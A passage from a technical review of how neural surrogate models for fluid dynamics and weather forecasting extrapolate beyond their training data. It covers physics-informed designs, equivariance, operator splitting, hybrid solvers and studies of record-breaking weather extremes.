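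The ranking also changes further from the training regime. At Re 100,000, retrieval was worse than the Fourier neural operator and even worse than persistence, which assumes that nothing changes. This was probably because the stored flows no longer resembled the new ones. The U-Net was still the best, but only six points better than persistence. Shi limits all the claims to this one benchmark.

### Wider ranges in the SURF benchmark

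Some models remain much more accurate than others at new parameter values. In *SURF*, Künzli, Grötschla and colleagues (2023) trained two graph neural networks, MeshGraphNets (MGN) and EAGLE, on two-dimensional flow past a heated cylinder, then tested them on flows that differed in one respect. The scores below compare each model's error after 250 steps with that of the same design trained on the new conditions. A score of 1 means the two errors are equal.

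| What changed | MGN | EAGLE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wider parameter ranges | 1.30 | 1.08 |
| New shapes and a bent channel | 3.10 | 3.68 |
| Inflow that varies over time | 5.76 | 2.17 |

The test looks demanding because its parameters cover wider ranges than in training. The main inflow speed, for example, was between 1 and 10 m/s in training and between 0.5 and 20 m/s in the test. The cylinder's size and temperature and the fluid's thermal properties also varied more widely. If each parameter is spread evenly over its range, only about 2% of the test cases have every parameter within its training range.

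But the highest Reynolds number in the test was only about 2.4 times the highest in training, judging by the speeds and cylinder sizes, compared with ten times in Shi's experiment. Künzli and colleagues used only turbulent flows because they expected networks to have difficulty learning both laminar and turbulent regimes.

The networks' inputs also reflected what had changed. The inflow speed and the size of the cylinder are visible in the flow and the mesh, and each mesh node receives the fluid's thermal properties as inputs. Viscosity was not varied, whereas in Shi's test it changed and the models' inputs did not indicate the change. Künzli and colleagues also trained their networks on seven-step rollouts, which should reduce drift.

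Varying the inflow over time was harder for the models, although the speeds stayed closer to those in training. The flow can settle under a steady inflow, so the training data contain fewer of the states that a changing inflow produces. EAGLE's much better score than MGN's here is misleading, because both models had errors of roughly a quarter of the fields' standard deviation. MGN scored worse because its error was only 4% when it was trained on varying inflow, compared with 12% for EAGLE.

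Rotating the training flows by random angles improved both models' scores on a test set that combined new shapes, wider ranges and varying inflow. MGN's score improved from 3.32 to 1.95 and EAGLE's from 3.73 to 1.47. The fluid in the original data mostly moved in one direction, so rotation added local conditions that also occur in a bent channel or around a wing.

### Information missing from a coarse state

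Duraisamy argues that some rollout error would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training. A coarse grid stores only averages, and many fine-scale flows have the same averages. If those flows evolve differently, no function of the coarse state can predict all of them.

For example, suppose each coarse cell contains two fine values. The pairs (1, 1) and (3, −1) both have an average of 1. In Burgers' equation the flow of momentum is u²/2, which averages 0.5 for the first pair and 2.5 for the second. If both pairs are equally common, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 1.5, which matches neither. Averaging whole fields this way also removes fine detail, so the prediction is too smooth.

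A new regime also introduces bias. If the pair (3, −1) makes up nine tenths of the cases at a higher Reynolds number, the best prediction rises to 2.3, and a model that still predicts 1.5 is wrong on average as well as in each case. New training data can correct this bias but can't remove the scatter around the average.

Agdestein and Sanderse (2026) measured both effects in *Approaching the optimal closure*. They ran a solver on a coarse grid and used a network to predict the stress due to unresolved eddies from the velocity gradient at the same point. Three very different networks had errors of 44% to 45%. To find the lowest possible error, they sorted the data into groups with similar gradients and fitted the average stress in each group. This gave 43.9%, so the networks had almost no room for improvement.

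That limit applies to a single point's gradient. The surrounding flow contains more information, and Agdestein and Sanderse expect using it to lower the limit. Despite the 44% error, simulations with these networks closely reproduced the true flow's energy at each scale.

At a higher Reynolds number than any in training, the same calculation gave a limit of 48.6%. Networks without a Reynolds number as an input also removed the wrong amount of energy from the flow as conditions moved away from the training range. Agdestein and Sanderse largely corrected this by training at three viscosities and supplying a Reynolds number based on the size of the averaging filter. One network still removed about 1.5 times too much energy at the highest value. The correction worked less well on a different flow, a decaying vortex, where typical energy removal fell only from about twice to 1.8 times the correct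 value.

Earlier states can supply some of the missing information, because fine-scale flows that have the same averages now may have had different averages a moment ago. *On the Benefits of Memory for Modeling Time-Dependent PDEs* (2024) reports that neural operators with memory clearly outperformed those without it when the inputs were coarse or noisy. In *How Much Memory Do We Need?* (2026), the benefit depended on the resolution and the physical parameters, so the best use of memory may change in a new regime. Duraisamy's limit therefore depends on all the model's inputs, including earlier states.

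Chaos also limits long rollouts, but Duraisamy found that the errors of neural surrogates for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation typically grew a few times faster than chaos alone would explain. The Fourier neural operator left a small amount of energy in the finest waves, where the true solution has almost none. The extra error growth and the excess energy come from the surrogate and its training, so a better model, or a solver that periodically corrects the state, could reduce them.

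## Building known physics into the model

In Shi's test at a higher Reynolds number, the emulators didn't receive the viscosity as an input, although engineers usually know it and much else about the governing equation. A physics loss uses this knowledge only as a training penalty, which does little to improve predictions for cases that weren't sampled in training. Designers can instead build this knowledge into the model's inputs, layers or solver, where it applies to every case.

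### Dimensionless inputs

Suppose a network is trained to predict the pressure lost per metre of smooth pipe, using data for water with a kinematic viscosity of 10⁻⁶ m²/s, moving at 0.5 to 1 m/s through pipes 0.05 to 0.1 m wide. It is then used to predict the loss for air with a kinematic viscosity of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s, moving at 10 m/s through a 0.1 m pipe. If the network takes speed and viscosity as inputs, it has to extrapolate a long way in both, because the air's viscosity is 15 times the water's and its speed is ten times the highest in the training data.

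The Buckingham theorem offers a way around this. A relation between d physical quantities that involve k base units can be rewritten with d − k dimensionless groups. The pipe has five quantities (pressure loss per metre G, density ρ, speed U, diameter L and viscosity ν) and three units (mass, length and time), which leaves two groups:

Re = U L / ν,  f = 2 L G / (ρ U²)

The network now only has to learn how the friction factor f depends on the Reynolds number (Re). The water data cover Re from 25,000 to 100,000, and the air flow has an Re of about 67,000, so predicting f for the air flow is interpolation. The network returns an f of about 0.020, which corresponds to a pressure loss of 12 pascals per metre by the definition of f. Water at the same Re in the same pipe would lose 44 pascals per metre.

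*Dimensionless machine learning* (2022) makes the same point in general terms. Inputs whose ranges don't overlap can have identical distributions once they are made dimensionless. The paper conjectures that the benefit extends beyond such simple cases but leaves the proof to later work.

This works only if the inputs include every dimensionless group that matters. If the new pipe has bumps a hundredth of its diameter high, the friction factor at this Re is about 0.039, twice the smooth-pipe value, and a network that takes only Re as input can't account for the difference. Air at 200 m/s in a 5 mm pipe also has an Re of 67,000, but it moves at more than half the speed of sound, so its density changes along the pipe. The training data don't include this effect because the water never exceeded a thousandth of the speed of sound in water.

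Cheng, Zhang and He (2026), in *AI Buckingham*, point out that the theorem's groups aren't unique, that the theorem doesn't rank them, and that the dominant group can change between regimes. Their system searches data for the most informative groups. In one example, they used 483 simulations of a pressure gradient pushing an electrically conducting fluid through a duct across a magnetic field. The search found that one group was enough and that the magnetic field hardly affected it, so the system dropped the field from the formula.

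Cheng and colleagues rightly limit that finding to the sampled range, because a strong enough field slows the flow, and a surrogate built on the simplified formula would miss this effect. *Dimensionless learning based on information* (2025) puts a lower bound on the error of any model that uses a given set of groups. The bound would reveal a missing group that varied in the data, but not one that stayed almost constant.

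A known scaling law can also extend a prediction to new values of a dimensionless group. *Surrogate Model for Heat Transfer Prediction in Impinging Jet Arrays* (2025) does this for jets that strike a plate. A network predicted the pattern of heat transfer at Reynolds numbers below 2,000, and an equation then rescaled it for values up to 10,000. The rescaled pattern kept its main features, but the normalised mean absolute error rose from 0.016 to 0.11. Most of the added error probably comes from the scaling equation, because only that equation accounted for the higher Reynolds number.

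### Symmetry

If one rotates a whole experiment, the flow rotates with it. A network f has the same property, called equivariance, if f(Rx) = R f(x) for every rotation R and input x. Designers achieve this by restricting each layer to equivariant operations.

In *Symmetry in the Wild*, Rygiel, Suk and colleagues (2026) tested when this helps. They compared an equivariant transformer with an ordinary one of similar design at predicting the air flow around cars, which all faced the same way in the original data. The table gives the errors in pressure.

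| Model | Original orientation | Random orientations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 5.3% | 103% |
| Ordinary, trained on randomly rotated copies | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Equivariant | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The random orientations turn the wind along with the car, so the physical situation is the same and only the coordinates differ. The ordinary model still failed, and even rotations of up to 5° tripled its error. Training on rotated copies helped only within the range of rotations used in training. With training rotations of up to 30°, the error was 5.8% for tests in that range but 122% when the tests went up to 60°.

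On the original cars, however, the equivariant model was less accurate, with a velocity error of 2.2% compared with 1.3% for the ordinary model. When every car faces the same way, an ordinary network can learn that the air always arrives from one side, whereas an equivariant network has to infer from the car's shape which end is the front. The symmetry is therefore a disadvantage if the surrogate will only be used on cars facing that way.

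These tests don't cover a car in a crosswind. An equivariant network that receives only the car's shape must predict the flow as if the wind turned with the car, which is wrong if the wind direction is fixed. Rygiel and colleagues stress that the symmetry has to hold for the boundary conditions as well as the equation. Here that would mean giving the network the wind direction as an input.

Blood vessels have no standard orientation in the way that cars do, and equivariance helped in all three sets of simulated blood flow:

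| Data | Number of vessel shapes | Ordinary | Ordinary, rotated copies | Equivariant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart arteries | 2,000 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Aneurysms in the brain | 10,660 | 25.5% | 13.0% | 10.9% |
| Aneurysms in the abdomen | 100 | 57.5% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

These are errors in velocity. The advantage persisted in the largest data set, which is some evidence that built-in symmetry still helps when data is plentiful. But the inflow was the same for every vessel within each set, so the results apply to new shapes, not to new flow conditions.

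Orientation may also partly explain why surrogates perform poorly on new turbulent flows. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, McConkey, Balla and colleagues trained networks to recover fine detail from coarse turbulence data and found that handling new coordinate frames was a key part of generalising.

### Exact conservation

Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates*, tested symmetries and conservation laws separately and together. One of their systems was a closed basin of shallow water, where they conserved the water's volume by subtracting the average from each predicted change in surface height.

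Some rollouts with no constraints had grown to infinity by 25 hours, as had some with conservation alone. Conservation fixes a field's average but doesn't stop its values from growing without limit, because a peak of +1,000 and a trough of −1,000 still cancel. With conservation and symmetry under both rotation and reflection, the normalised error at 25 hours was 0.14.

In decaying turbulence, the normalised error after 60 seconds was 3.3 with no constraints, 1.7 with conservation of mass and momentum, 1.4 with the symmetries and 1.2 with all of these constraints. An error above 1 is roughly as bad as predicting no flow at all, so even the best network could no longer predict the individual eddies. It still reproduced the flow's energy at each scale better than the other networks did.

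Huang and Greenberg also tested the shallow-water networks on new starting conditions. The networks had trained on waves from a raised square of water and were tested on an L-shaped one, and the fully constrained network again did best. Physical parameters such as viscosity stayed the same, so this test doesn't show how the networks would perform in a new physical regime. Ocean measurements were a harder test. The constrained network's predictions twelve hours ahead had a correlation of 0.45 with the observed currents, compared with 0.01 for the unconstrained network. At five days, the constrained network's correlation had fallen to 0.11.

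Hamiltonian neural networks, which Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2019, conserve energy in a different way. The network outputs a single number H for a position q and momentum p, and the motion follows from its derivatives:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

By the chain rule, dH/dt is then (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero. The motion conserves H whatever the weights are.

However, H is only the network's estimate of the energy. For a pendulum in suitable units, the true energy is p²/2 + 1 − cos q. If the training data contain only swings of up to 0.3 radians, the formula p²/2 + q²/2 fits them almost as well, because the two expressions for the potential energy differ by less than 1% there. A pendulum pushed from its lowest point with a momentum of 2.1 has a true energy of 2.2, which is more than the 2 it needs to go over the top. A model that learned the second formula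 would instead predict that the pendulum swings out to 2.1 radians and comes back, even though the model conserves its learned energy exactly. Friction is a further problem because it makes the real pendulum lose energy, which this model can't represent.

### Training across scales

Rotation leaves the governing equation unchanged, but zooming in changes its coefficients in a known way. Li, Lanthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Scale-Consistent Learning for Partial Differential Equations*, use this to make new training examples from old ones:

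1. Take a simulated flow in a box and cut out a smaller box, say half as wide.
2. Use the known values along the cut as the boundary condition.
3. Stretch the small box to the size of the original.
4. Adjust the parameters to match. For a box half as wide, the Reynolds number is half as large.

The network receives the physical parameter as an input. In one test, the training simulations for Burgers' equation all had a viscosity of 1/400, and the networks then had to predict flows at 1/100. The errors show that the cropped examples and the extra input depend on each other:

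| | Without cropped examples | With cropped examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourier neural operator, no viscosity input | 28.6% | 27.8% |
| New design, viscosity as an input | 24.9% | 5.9% |

A network can't learn how viscosity affects the flow if every training example has the same viscosity. If viscosity varies across the examples but isn't one of the network's inputs, the network has to fit a compromise between the different flows.

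For the Navier–Stokes equations, the training data had a Reynolds number of 1,000. At 10,000, the error was 18.3% for a Fourier neural operator, 13.8% for the new design without cropped examples, and 11.5% for the new design with them, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the architecture. Cropping produces only lower Reynolds numbers, and it gave the largest proportional improvement there, roughly halving the new design's error at 250 from 0.7% to 0.36%.

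These figures look far better than the 34.7% that Shi reported for a U-Net at 10,000, but the two tests are very different. Shi kept the grid unchanged, while Li, Lanthaler and colleagues used a grid four times as fine at 10,000 as at 1,000, so the small eddies stayed about the same size relative to the grid cells.

In principle, training can also go upwards in scale. The network predicts the solution on a larger box for which no reference solution is available, and training penalises it if this prediction disagrees, on part of the box, with its prediction for that part alone. Li, Lanthaler and colleagues prove for one steady equation that an operator must be right everywhere if it satisfies this consistency exactly and is right for nearly constant coefficients. Intuitively, a smooth coefficient looks nearly constant if one zooms in far enough.

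A trained network satisfies the condition only approximately, and extrapolating upward was much harder than extrapolating downward. For the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency, training covered wavenumbers of 5, 10 and 25. At wavenumbers of 1 and 2, the method reduced the error from over 130% for the Fourier neural operator to below 10%. At 50, every network had an error of around 100%, about the same as predicting zero. The cropped examples can also reduce accuracy, and they raised a U-Net's error at the training Reynolds number from 0.8% to 13.8%.

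### A separate operator for each term

A governing equation is usually a sum of terms for different physical effects. *Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators* keeps that sum and replaces only the nonlinear terms with networks. For incompressible flow, the model is

dv/dt = −C(v) + ν ∇²v

where v is the velocity. The network C covers convection and pressure, and a fixed finite-difference formula computes the friction term. A new viscosity changes the multiplier ν and leaves the network alone, exactly as in the true equation.

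The researchers compared this with two networks, one that predicts the next state directly and one that predicts the whole rate of change. The table gives normalised errors for new viscosities and new kinds of starting state.

| Network type | Next state | Whole rate of change | Separate terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourier neural operator | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| U-Net | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
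| Vision transformer | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Convolutional neural operator | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| U-shaped neural operator | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Most of the gain comes from predicting a rate of change, which requires no knowledge of the equation's individual terms. Such a model starts from the current state and adds a small change, so a poor network probably causes less error. Splitting the equation clearly improved only two of the five network types, and it slightly increased the error for another. Since the viscosity ν and the starting states changed together, the tests can't isolate the effect of including ν explicitly.

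The method needs the full equation, and *Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators* warns that there is no general rule for splitting an equation. Different splits of the same equation can perform very differently.

*Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting* doesn't require the user to know the equation of the new case. It builds on DISCO, a model in which one network reads a short stretch of a simulation and produces the weights of a second, smaller network that advances the state. The method works like this:

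1. Train DISCO on simulations that each contain a single physical effect, such as pure advection (transport by a steady flow) or pure diffusion.
2. Store a small network, or operator, for each kind of training simulation.
3. For a new case, take 16 observed snapshots and search for the combination of up to five stored operators that reproduces them best.
4. Predict the future by applying those operators in turn within each time step.

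Advection shows why this can extrapolate. Moving a profile at speed 1, again at speed 1 and then at speed 0.5 for the same length of time has the same effect as moving it once at speed 2.5. Training covered speeds and diffusion coefficients of up to 1, and the tests covered values from 1 to 3. All the models received the same 16 snapshots, and these are their normalised errors:

| Model | Higher advection speeds | Higher diffusion coefficients |
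| --- | --- | --- |
| MPP, a transformer designed for many kinds of physics | 0.588 | 0.409 |
| Fourier neural operator | 0.492 | 0.166 |
| DISCO without the search | 0.768 | 0.159 |
| DISCO with search and splitting | 0.052 | 0.002 |

The researchers report gains of tenfold for advection speed and over two hundredfold for the diffusion coefficient, and their text suggests that the comparison is with DISCO. However, their published errors give those ratios only for MPP. The gains are about fifteenfold and eightyfold over DISCO, and about ninefold and eightyfold over the best alternative in each test.

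The same search also combined effects that had appeared only separately in training. Combining the operators for frictionless flow and pure diffusion gave an error of 0.066 on the Navier–Stokes equations, compared with 0.198 for the best alternative. For nonlinear advection with diffusion, however, four of the five other models did better than the search.

Because the method combines operators, five of them can't take it beyond five times the highest training speed. A more serious limit for fluids is that diffusion terms only add up. A combination can reach a higher viscosity than any in training, but not a lower nonzero one, and a higher Reynolds number usually requires lower viscosity. Errors in the individual operators also carry over, and the least accurate operator largely determines the accuracy of the combination.

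### Solvers with a learned part

A hybrid model uses a numerical solver for most of the equation. Kochkov and colleagues made the approach well known in 2021 with a solver for two-dimensional turbulence in which a neural network supplied or corrected part of the calculation on a coarse grid. They trained the network by backpropagating through the solver, so it learned from errors over several time steps.

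In turbulence, the missing part has a precise form. A coarse solver stores averages over its cells, written here with a bar. Averaging the Navier–Stokes equation leaves one term that the averages don't determine:

∂ū/∂t + ∇·(ū ū) = −∇p̄ + (1/Re) ∇²ū − ∇·τ

Here τ is the stress due to eddies smaller than a cell, and it equals the average of u u minus ū ū. If u has the fine values 3 and −1 in a cell, the average of u² is 5 and the square of the average is 1, so τ is 4. A closure is a formula or a network that estimates τ from the coarse flow.

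At a higher Reynolds number, the solver uses the new coefficient exactly, and only the closure has to extrapolate. How far it has to go depends on the grid. Away from walls, turbulence theory estimates the typical speed difference across a cell of width Δ as (εΔ)^(1/3), where ε is the rate at which the flow loses energy per unit of mass. The Reynolds number of a single cell is therefore

Re_cell = ε^(1/3) Δ^(4/3) / ν

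If the viscosity falls tenfold on the same grid, this number rises tenfold and may leave the closure's training range. Keeping it constant requires cells 5.6 times narrower, or almost 180 times as many cells in three dimensions. The developer can either use the finer grid or trust the closure on unfamiliar inputs.

This fits the results on learned closures described earlier. Those closures transferred to new Reynolds numbers mainly when the grid cells stayed the same size relative to the small eddies, or when the network took as an input a Reynolds number based on the size of the averaging filter.

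Flow near walls is harder to model because the eddies are smaller closer to the surface and a coarse grid can't resolve them. A wall model estimates friction at the wall from the flow a little further out. *General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I* (2025) gives its network three dimensionless inputs. Its developers chose them with the method from *Dimensionless learning based on information*, which estimates the lowest possible error for each number of inputs.

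A more cautious hybrid approach uses the surrogate only for a first guess. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026) does this for steady flow around airfoils and wings. The surrogate predicts the whole flow, and the solver refines that prediction with Newton's method.

A good starting guess reduces the number of steps a solver needs. To solve x² = 2, Newton's method replaces x with (x + 2/x)/2 at each step. From a guess of 1.5, it gets the first eight digits of √2 right in three steps, and from 100 it takes ten. The answer is the same either way, so a surrogate that supplies a poor guess slows the solver but doesn't make the result less accurate.

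The initial guess can also affect which solution the solver finds. When solving x² = 2, for example, the method converges to −√2 if it starts from −1. Similarly, if a wing has more than one steady flow under the same conditions, a bad initial prediction for an unfamiliar shape could lead the solver to the wrong flow or prevent it from converging. The solver also relies on a turbulence model, and refining the solution does not correct that model's errors.

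### How much the learned part contributes

In the pipe example, the supplied physics alone extends the predictions from water to air, since the network only interpolates between Reynolds numbers seen in training. Likewise, the equivariant network was exactly as accurate on the rotated cars as on the originals because its built-in symmetry makes the two problems equivalent.

Splitting supplies the rule that effects add up, but it requires more of the learned part because each operator has to act on states unlike those in its own training simulations. *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting* prepares for this by inferring an operator from one simulation and training it to advance another with the same coefficients. Without that step, the error at higher advection speeds rose from 0.052 to 0.406, not much lower than that of a Fourier neural operator without splitting.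 On the Navier–Stokes equations, leaving out a similar training step raised the error from 0.066 to 0.563.

Running a hybrid model's solver with the learned part switched off shows how much the learned part contributes. In the two-metre heated cavity that Bao and colleagues simulated, the learned correction made the temperature predictions slightly less accurate, so whatever accuracy the hybrid had came from the coarse solver. Studies of learned closures should report this solver-only baseline at both the training Reynolds number and the new one.

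### When the supplied physics is incomplete

*Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting* directly tests the effect of missing physics. The stored operators covered only advection and diffusion, but the researchers added a nonlinear term of strength s to the test cases. The true diffusion coefficient was 0.3 throughout.

| Strength s | Error without the search | Error with the search | Estimated diffusion coefficient |
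| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.319 | 0.055 | 0.316 |
| 0.1 | 0.417 | 0.089 | 0.279 |
| 0.25 | 0.704 | 0.184 | 0.276 |
| 0.5 | 0.843 | 0.414 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.817 | 0.797 | 0.048 |

Leaving out the nonlinear term did little harm when the term was small. As the term grew, the estimated diffusion fell below its true value, probably because the nonlinear term steepens the profile and weaker diffusion has a similar effect over a short time. The estimated advection speed stayed within 4% of its true value of 0.5 even when the predictions were useless, so a plausible coefficient is poor evidence that the model has the right equation.

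Supplied physics can also be wrong in its structure. In a compressible gas, the pressure P follows

∂P/∂t = −v·∇P − γ P (∇·v)

where γ is a property of the gas. As *Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators* writes its model, one network covers both terms and γ multiplies the whole of it. At a new γ, the model therefore rescales the first term, which shouldn't change. Even so, with Fourier neural operators the error on new gases and starting states was 5.7%, compared with 7.6% for a single network without the split. Roughly right structure was evidently good enough for that test, but the mismatch should grow as γ moves further from its training values.

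A learned correction can compensate for missing physics within the training range but fail outside it. Suppose the true drag on an object is v + 0.1v², the supplied formula has only the term in v, and the training speeds run from 0 to 1. Fitting the formula's coefficient gives 1.075, and the fitted formula approximates the true drag well enough in that range. At a speed of 10, it predicts a drag of 10.75, but the true value is 20.

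If the coefficient is kept at 1 and a ReLU network learns the remainder, the network can match 0.1v² very closely up to a speed of 1. Beyond that it continues in roughly a straight line, and the total at a speed of 10 comes to 11.9. The supplied term extrapolates perfectly, but the learned term extrapolates no better than it would in any other network. A few measurements at high speed would improve this model more than a better fit at low speed.

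## Weather and climate models outside the historical record

Weather and climate modeling is the largest practical test of whether surrogates can extrapolate. Learned weather models train on about four decades of data, but forecasters need to warn of storms stronger than any in that record, and climate scientists want to simulate a warmer planet.

### What the models take in and predict

A learned weather model usually emulates the global atmosphere one time step at a time. FourCastNet, for example, takes 20 atmospheric variables on a quarter-degree grid and predicts their values six hours later. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physical model with observations. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, write that such models run 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast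 as leading numerical models.

NeuralGCM is a hybrid model in which a conventional solver, the dynamical core, computes the large-scale motion and a neural network supplies the effects of processes too small for the grid. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) describes training the network with rollouts of six hours to five days. In a climate run, the user prescribes the sea-surface temperature, sea ice and sunlight, and the model computes the atmosphere. It has no input for greenhouse gases.

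### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun and colleagues tested extrapolation by withholding strong storms from FourCastNet's training data. They made five versions of the 1979–2015 data and trained five networks from scratch on each. A tropical cyclone is stronger when the pressure at its centre is lower. In ERA5, a central pressure below 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above on the five-category hurricane scale, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5.

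| Snapshots removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
| --- | --- |
| None | fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, but none with a strong tropical cyclone | about the same |
| All those with a strong tropical cyclone anywhere (also a quarter) | pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Those with a strong cyclone in the Western Pacific | in that basin, much better than with none anywhere, but worse than with the full data |
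| Those with a strong cyclone in the North Atlantic | in that basin, likewise |

The test set contained 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, each with 51 slightly different starting states. Networks trained without strong cyclones intensified a weak storm for about a day, until its pressure approached 988 hPa, and then almost stopped intensifying it. They weakened storms that were already past that threshold at the start of the forecast. Removing training data at random didn't have this effect, so the smaller training set wasn't the cause.

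Ordinary scores did not reveal the problem, because the networks trained without strong cyclones were as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the strongest cyclones. Tracks depend mostly on large-scale winds, which aren't unusual even when the storm is unusually strong. But *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, another learned model, predicted tracks more accurately than numerical models overall but not when typhoons made rare sudden turns.

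Low pressure was not itself new to these networks, because their training data included many midlatitude cyclones below 988 hPa. But those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. The balance of forces differs too. Above the layer of air slowed by surface friction, the wind speed V at a distance r from the centre of a tropical cyclone approximately satisfies

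g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The ratio of the two terms on the right is V/(fr), a local dimensionless number. For a wind of 50 m/s at 50 km from the centre of a hurricane at 20° north, it is about 20. For 30 m/s at 500 km from the centre of a storm at 50° north, it is about 0.5. Two storms with the same central pressure can therefore have very different local physics.

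When the training data still included strong cyclones from other ocean basins, the networks predicted that every test storm would intensify, and many of the predicted pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as with the full data. This is the "global extrapolation through local interpolation" that Bao and colleagues hoped for in reactor simulations. The result was not guaranteed, because the inputs implicitly reveal the location and a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. Sun and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap from the full-data forecasts may be due to having fewer strong storms in training.

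Within about 200 km of the centre, the networks' forecasts still violated the balance of forces in the equation above, and training on strong cyclones made no clear difference to this. Sun and colleagues therefore doubt that this violation was the main cause of the failure, or that enforcing the balance would fix the forecasts.

They tested only one model and one kind of extreme, though they expect other models that learn in the same way to have the same limitation. Dubai's rainfall in 2024 offers some evidence that learned models can apply what they learn in one region to another. The learned model GraphCast predicted the rainfall well, even though it was unprecedented there. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that such predictions are possible when similar events have happened elsewhere.

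### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution numerical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They note that earlier case studies had mixed results. Learned models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well, for example, but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

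A record here is a value beyond anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. Over land, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three learned models beat it on wind. On the records, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts.

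The learned models predicted too few records. They also underpredicted temperatures during heat records, and the error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of an "implicit cap" near the most extreme training value. The results for 2018 were similar.

A record of this kind is extrapolation in one variable at one place and time of year. A record temperature for January may be ordinary in July, or in January a thousand kilometres further south. Sun and colleagues point out that learned weather models often scale each variable by its global average and spread, so a local record may still fall within the range of the model's training data.

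Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object to comparing HRES with models trained to minimise squared error, because those models predict the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one of them. Suppose the record is 39 °C and the temperature is equally likely to reach 36 °C or 40 °C. The average is 38 °C, so even a perfect model of this kind would never predict a new record, although one would be set half the time.

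This could explain why the learned models predicted too few records. It also weakens the evidence for a cap, since an average falls further short of a more extreme outcome. But it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records. If the temperature reaches 40 °C, the average is wrong by 2 degrees, while a random choice between the two outcomes is wrong by 0 or 4 degrees, which gives a root-mean-square error of 2.8. To do better than the average, HRES must contain extra information about the records or share errors with the data used to score it.

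HRES may share errors with the analyses used to score it. In the main test, Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analyses, which are the starting states of ECMWF's own forecasts, and scored the learned models against ERA5. HRES also outperformed two operational learned models when they scored all three against the operational analyses, but those analyses come from the physical model behind HRES.

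### Comparing probabilities

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two learned models, GenCast and FGN (operational names WeatherGen and WeatherNext2), against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They also tested the ECMWF ensemble after a simple statistical correction of its average and spread.

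The Brier score in the table is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if it did not.

| Heat records | ECMWF ensemble | Corrected ensemble | GenCast | FGN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement in Brier score three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Share of records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
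| Observed records divided by predicted records | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | about 0.97 |

On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble from 36 hours earlier, but the learned models, especially GenCast, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the true value.

The simple correction removed most of the complete misses, so they came mainly from too little spread among the ensemble's forecasts, not from a failure of its physics. However, the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and the learned models still had better Brier scores.

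The choice of reference data probably exaggerates the learned models' advantage. Wessel and colleagues took the record thresholds from ERA5 but the true temperatures from ECMWF's operational analyses. By these thresholds, the analyses contained 795,818 records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Where the analyses are systematically warmer than ERA5, they can exceed its records without any unusual weather. GenCast and FGN had been fine-tuned on such analyses, so they could learn this difference. When they were scored against ERA5, their lead shrank or reversed, depending on the time of day. By contrast, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble in 2020 when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all when scored against the analyses.

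Weather stations give a fairer comparison because each can be judged against its own history. At 5,778 stations, FGN's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. But about half of the station records were still hotter than every forecast from the learned models, while 62–63% were hotter than every forecast from the physics-based ensemble.

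Wessel and colleagues accept that learned models may still extrapolate poorly, but they claim that these models' forecasts of record heat are no longer worse than those of the operational physics-based ensemble. The study covers one year and one variable, temperature, which varies more smoothly than rain or cyclone winds.

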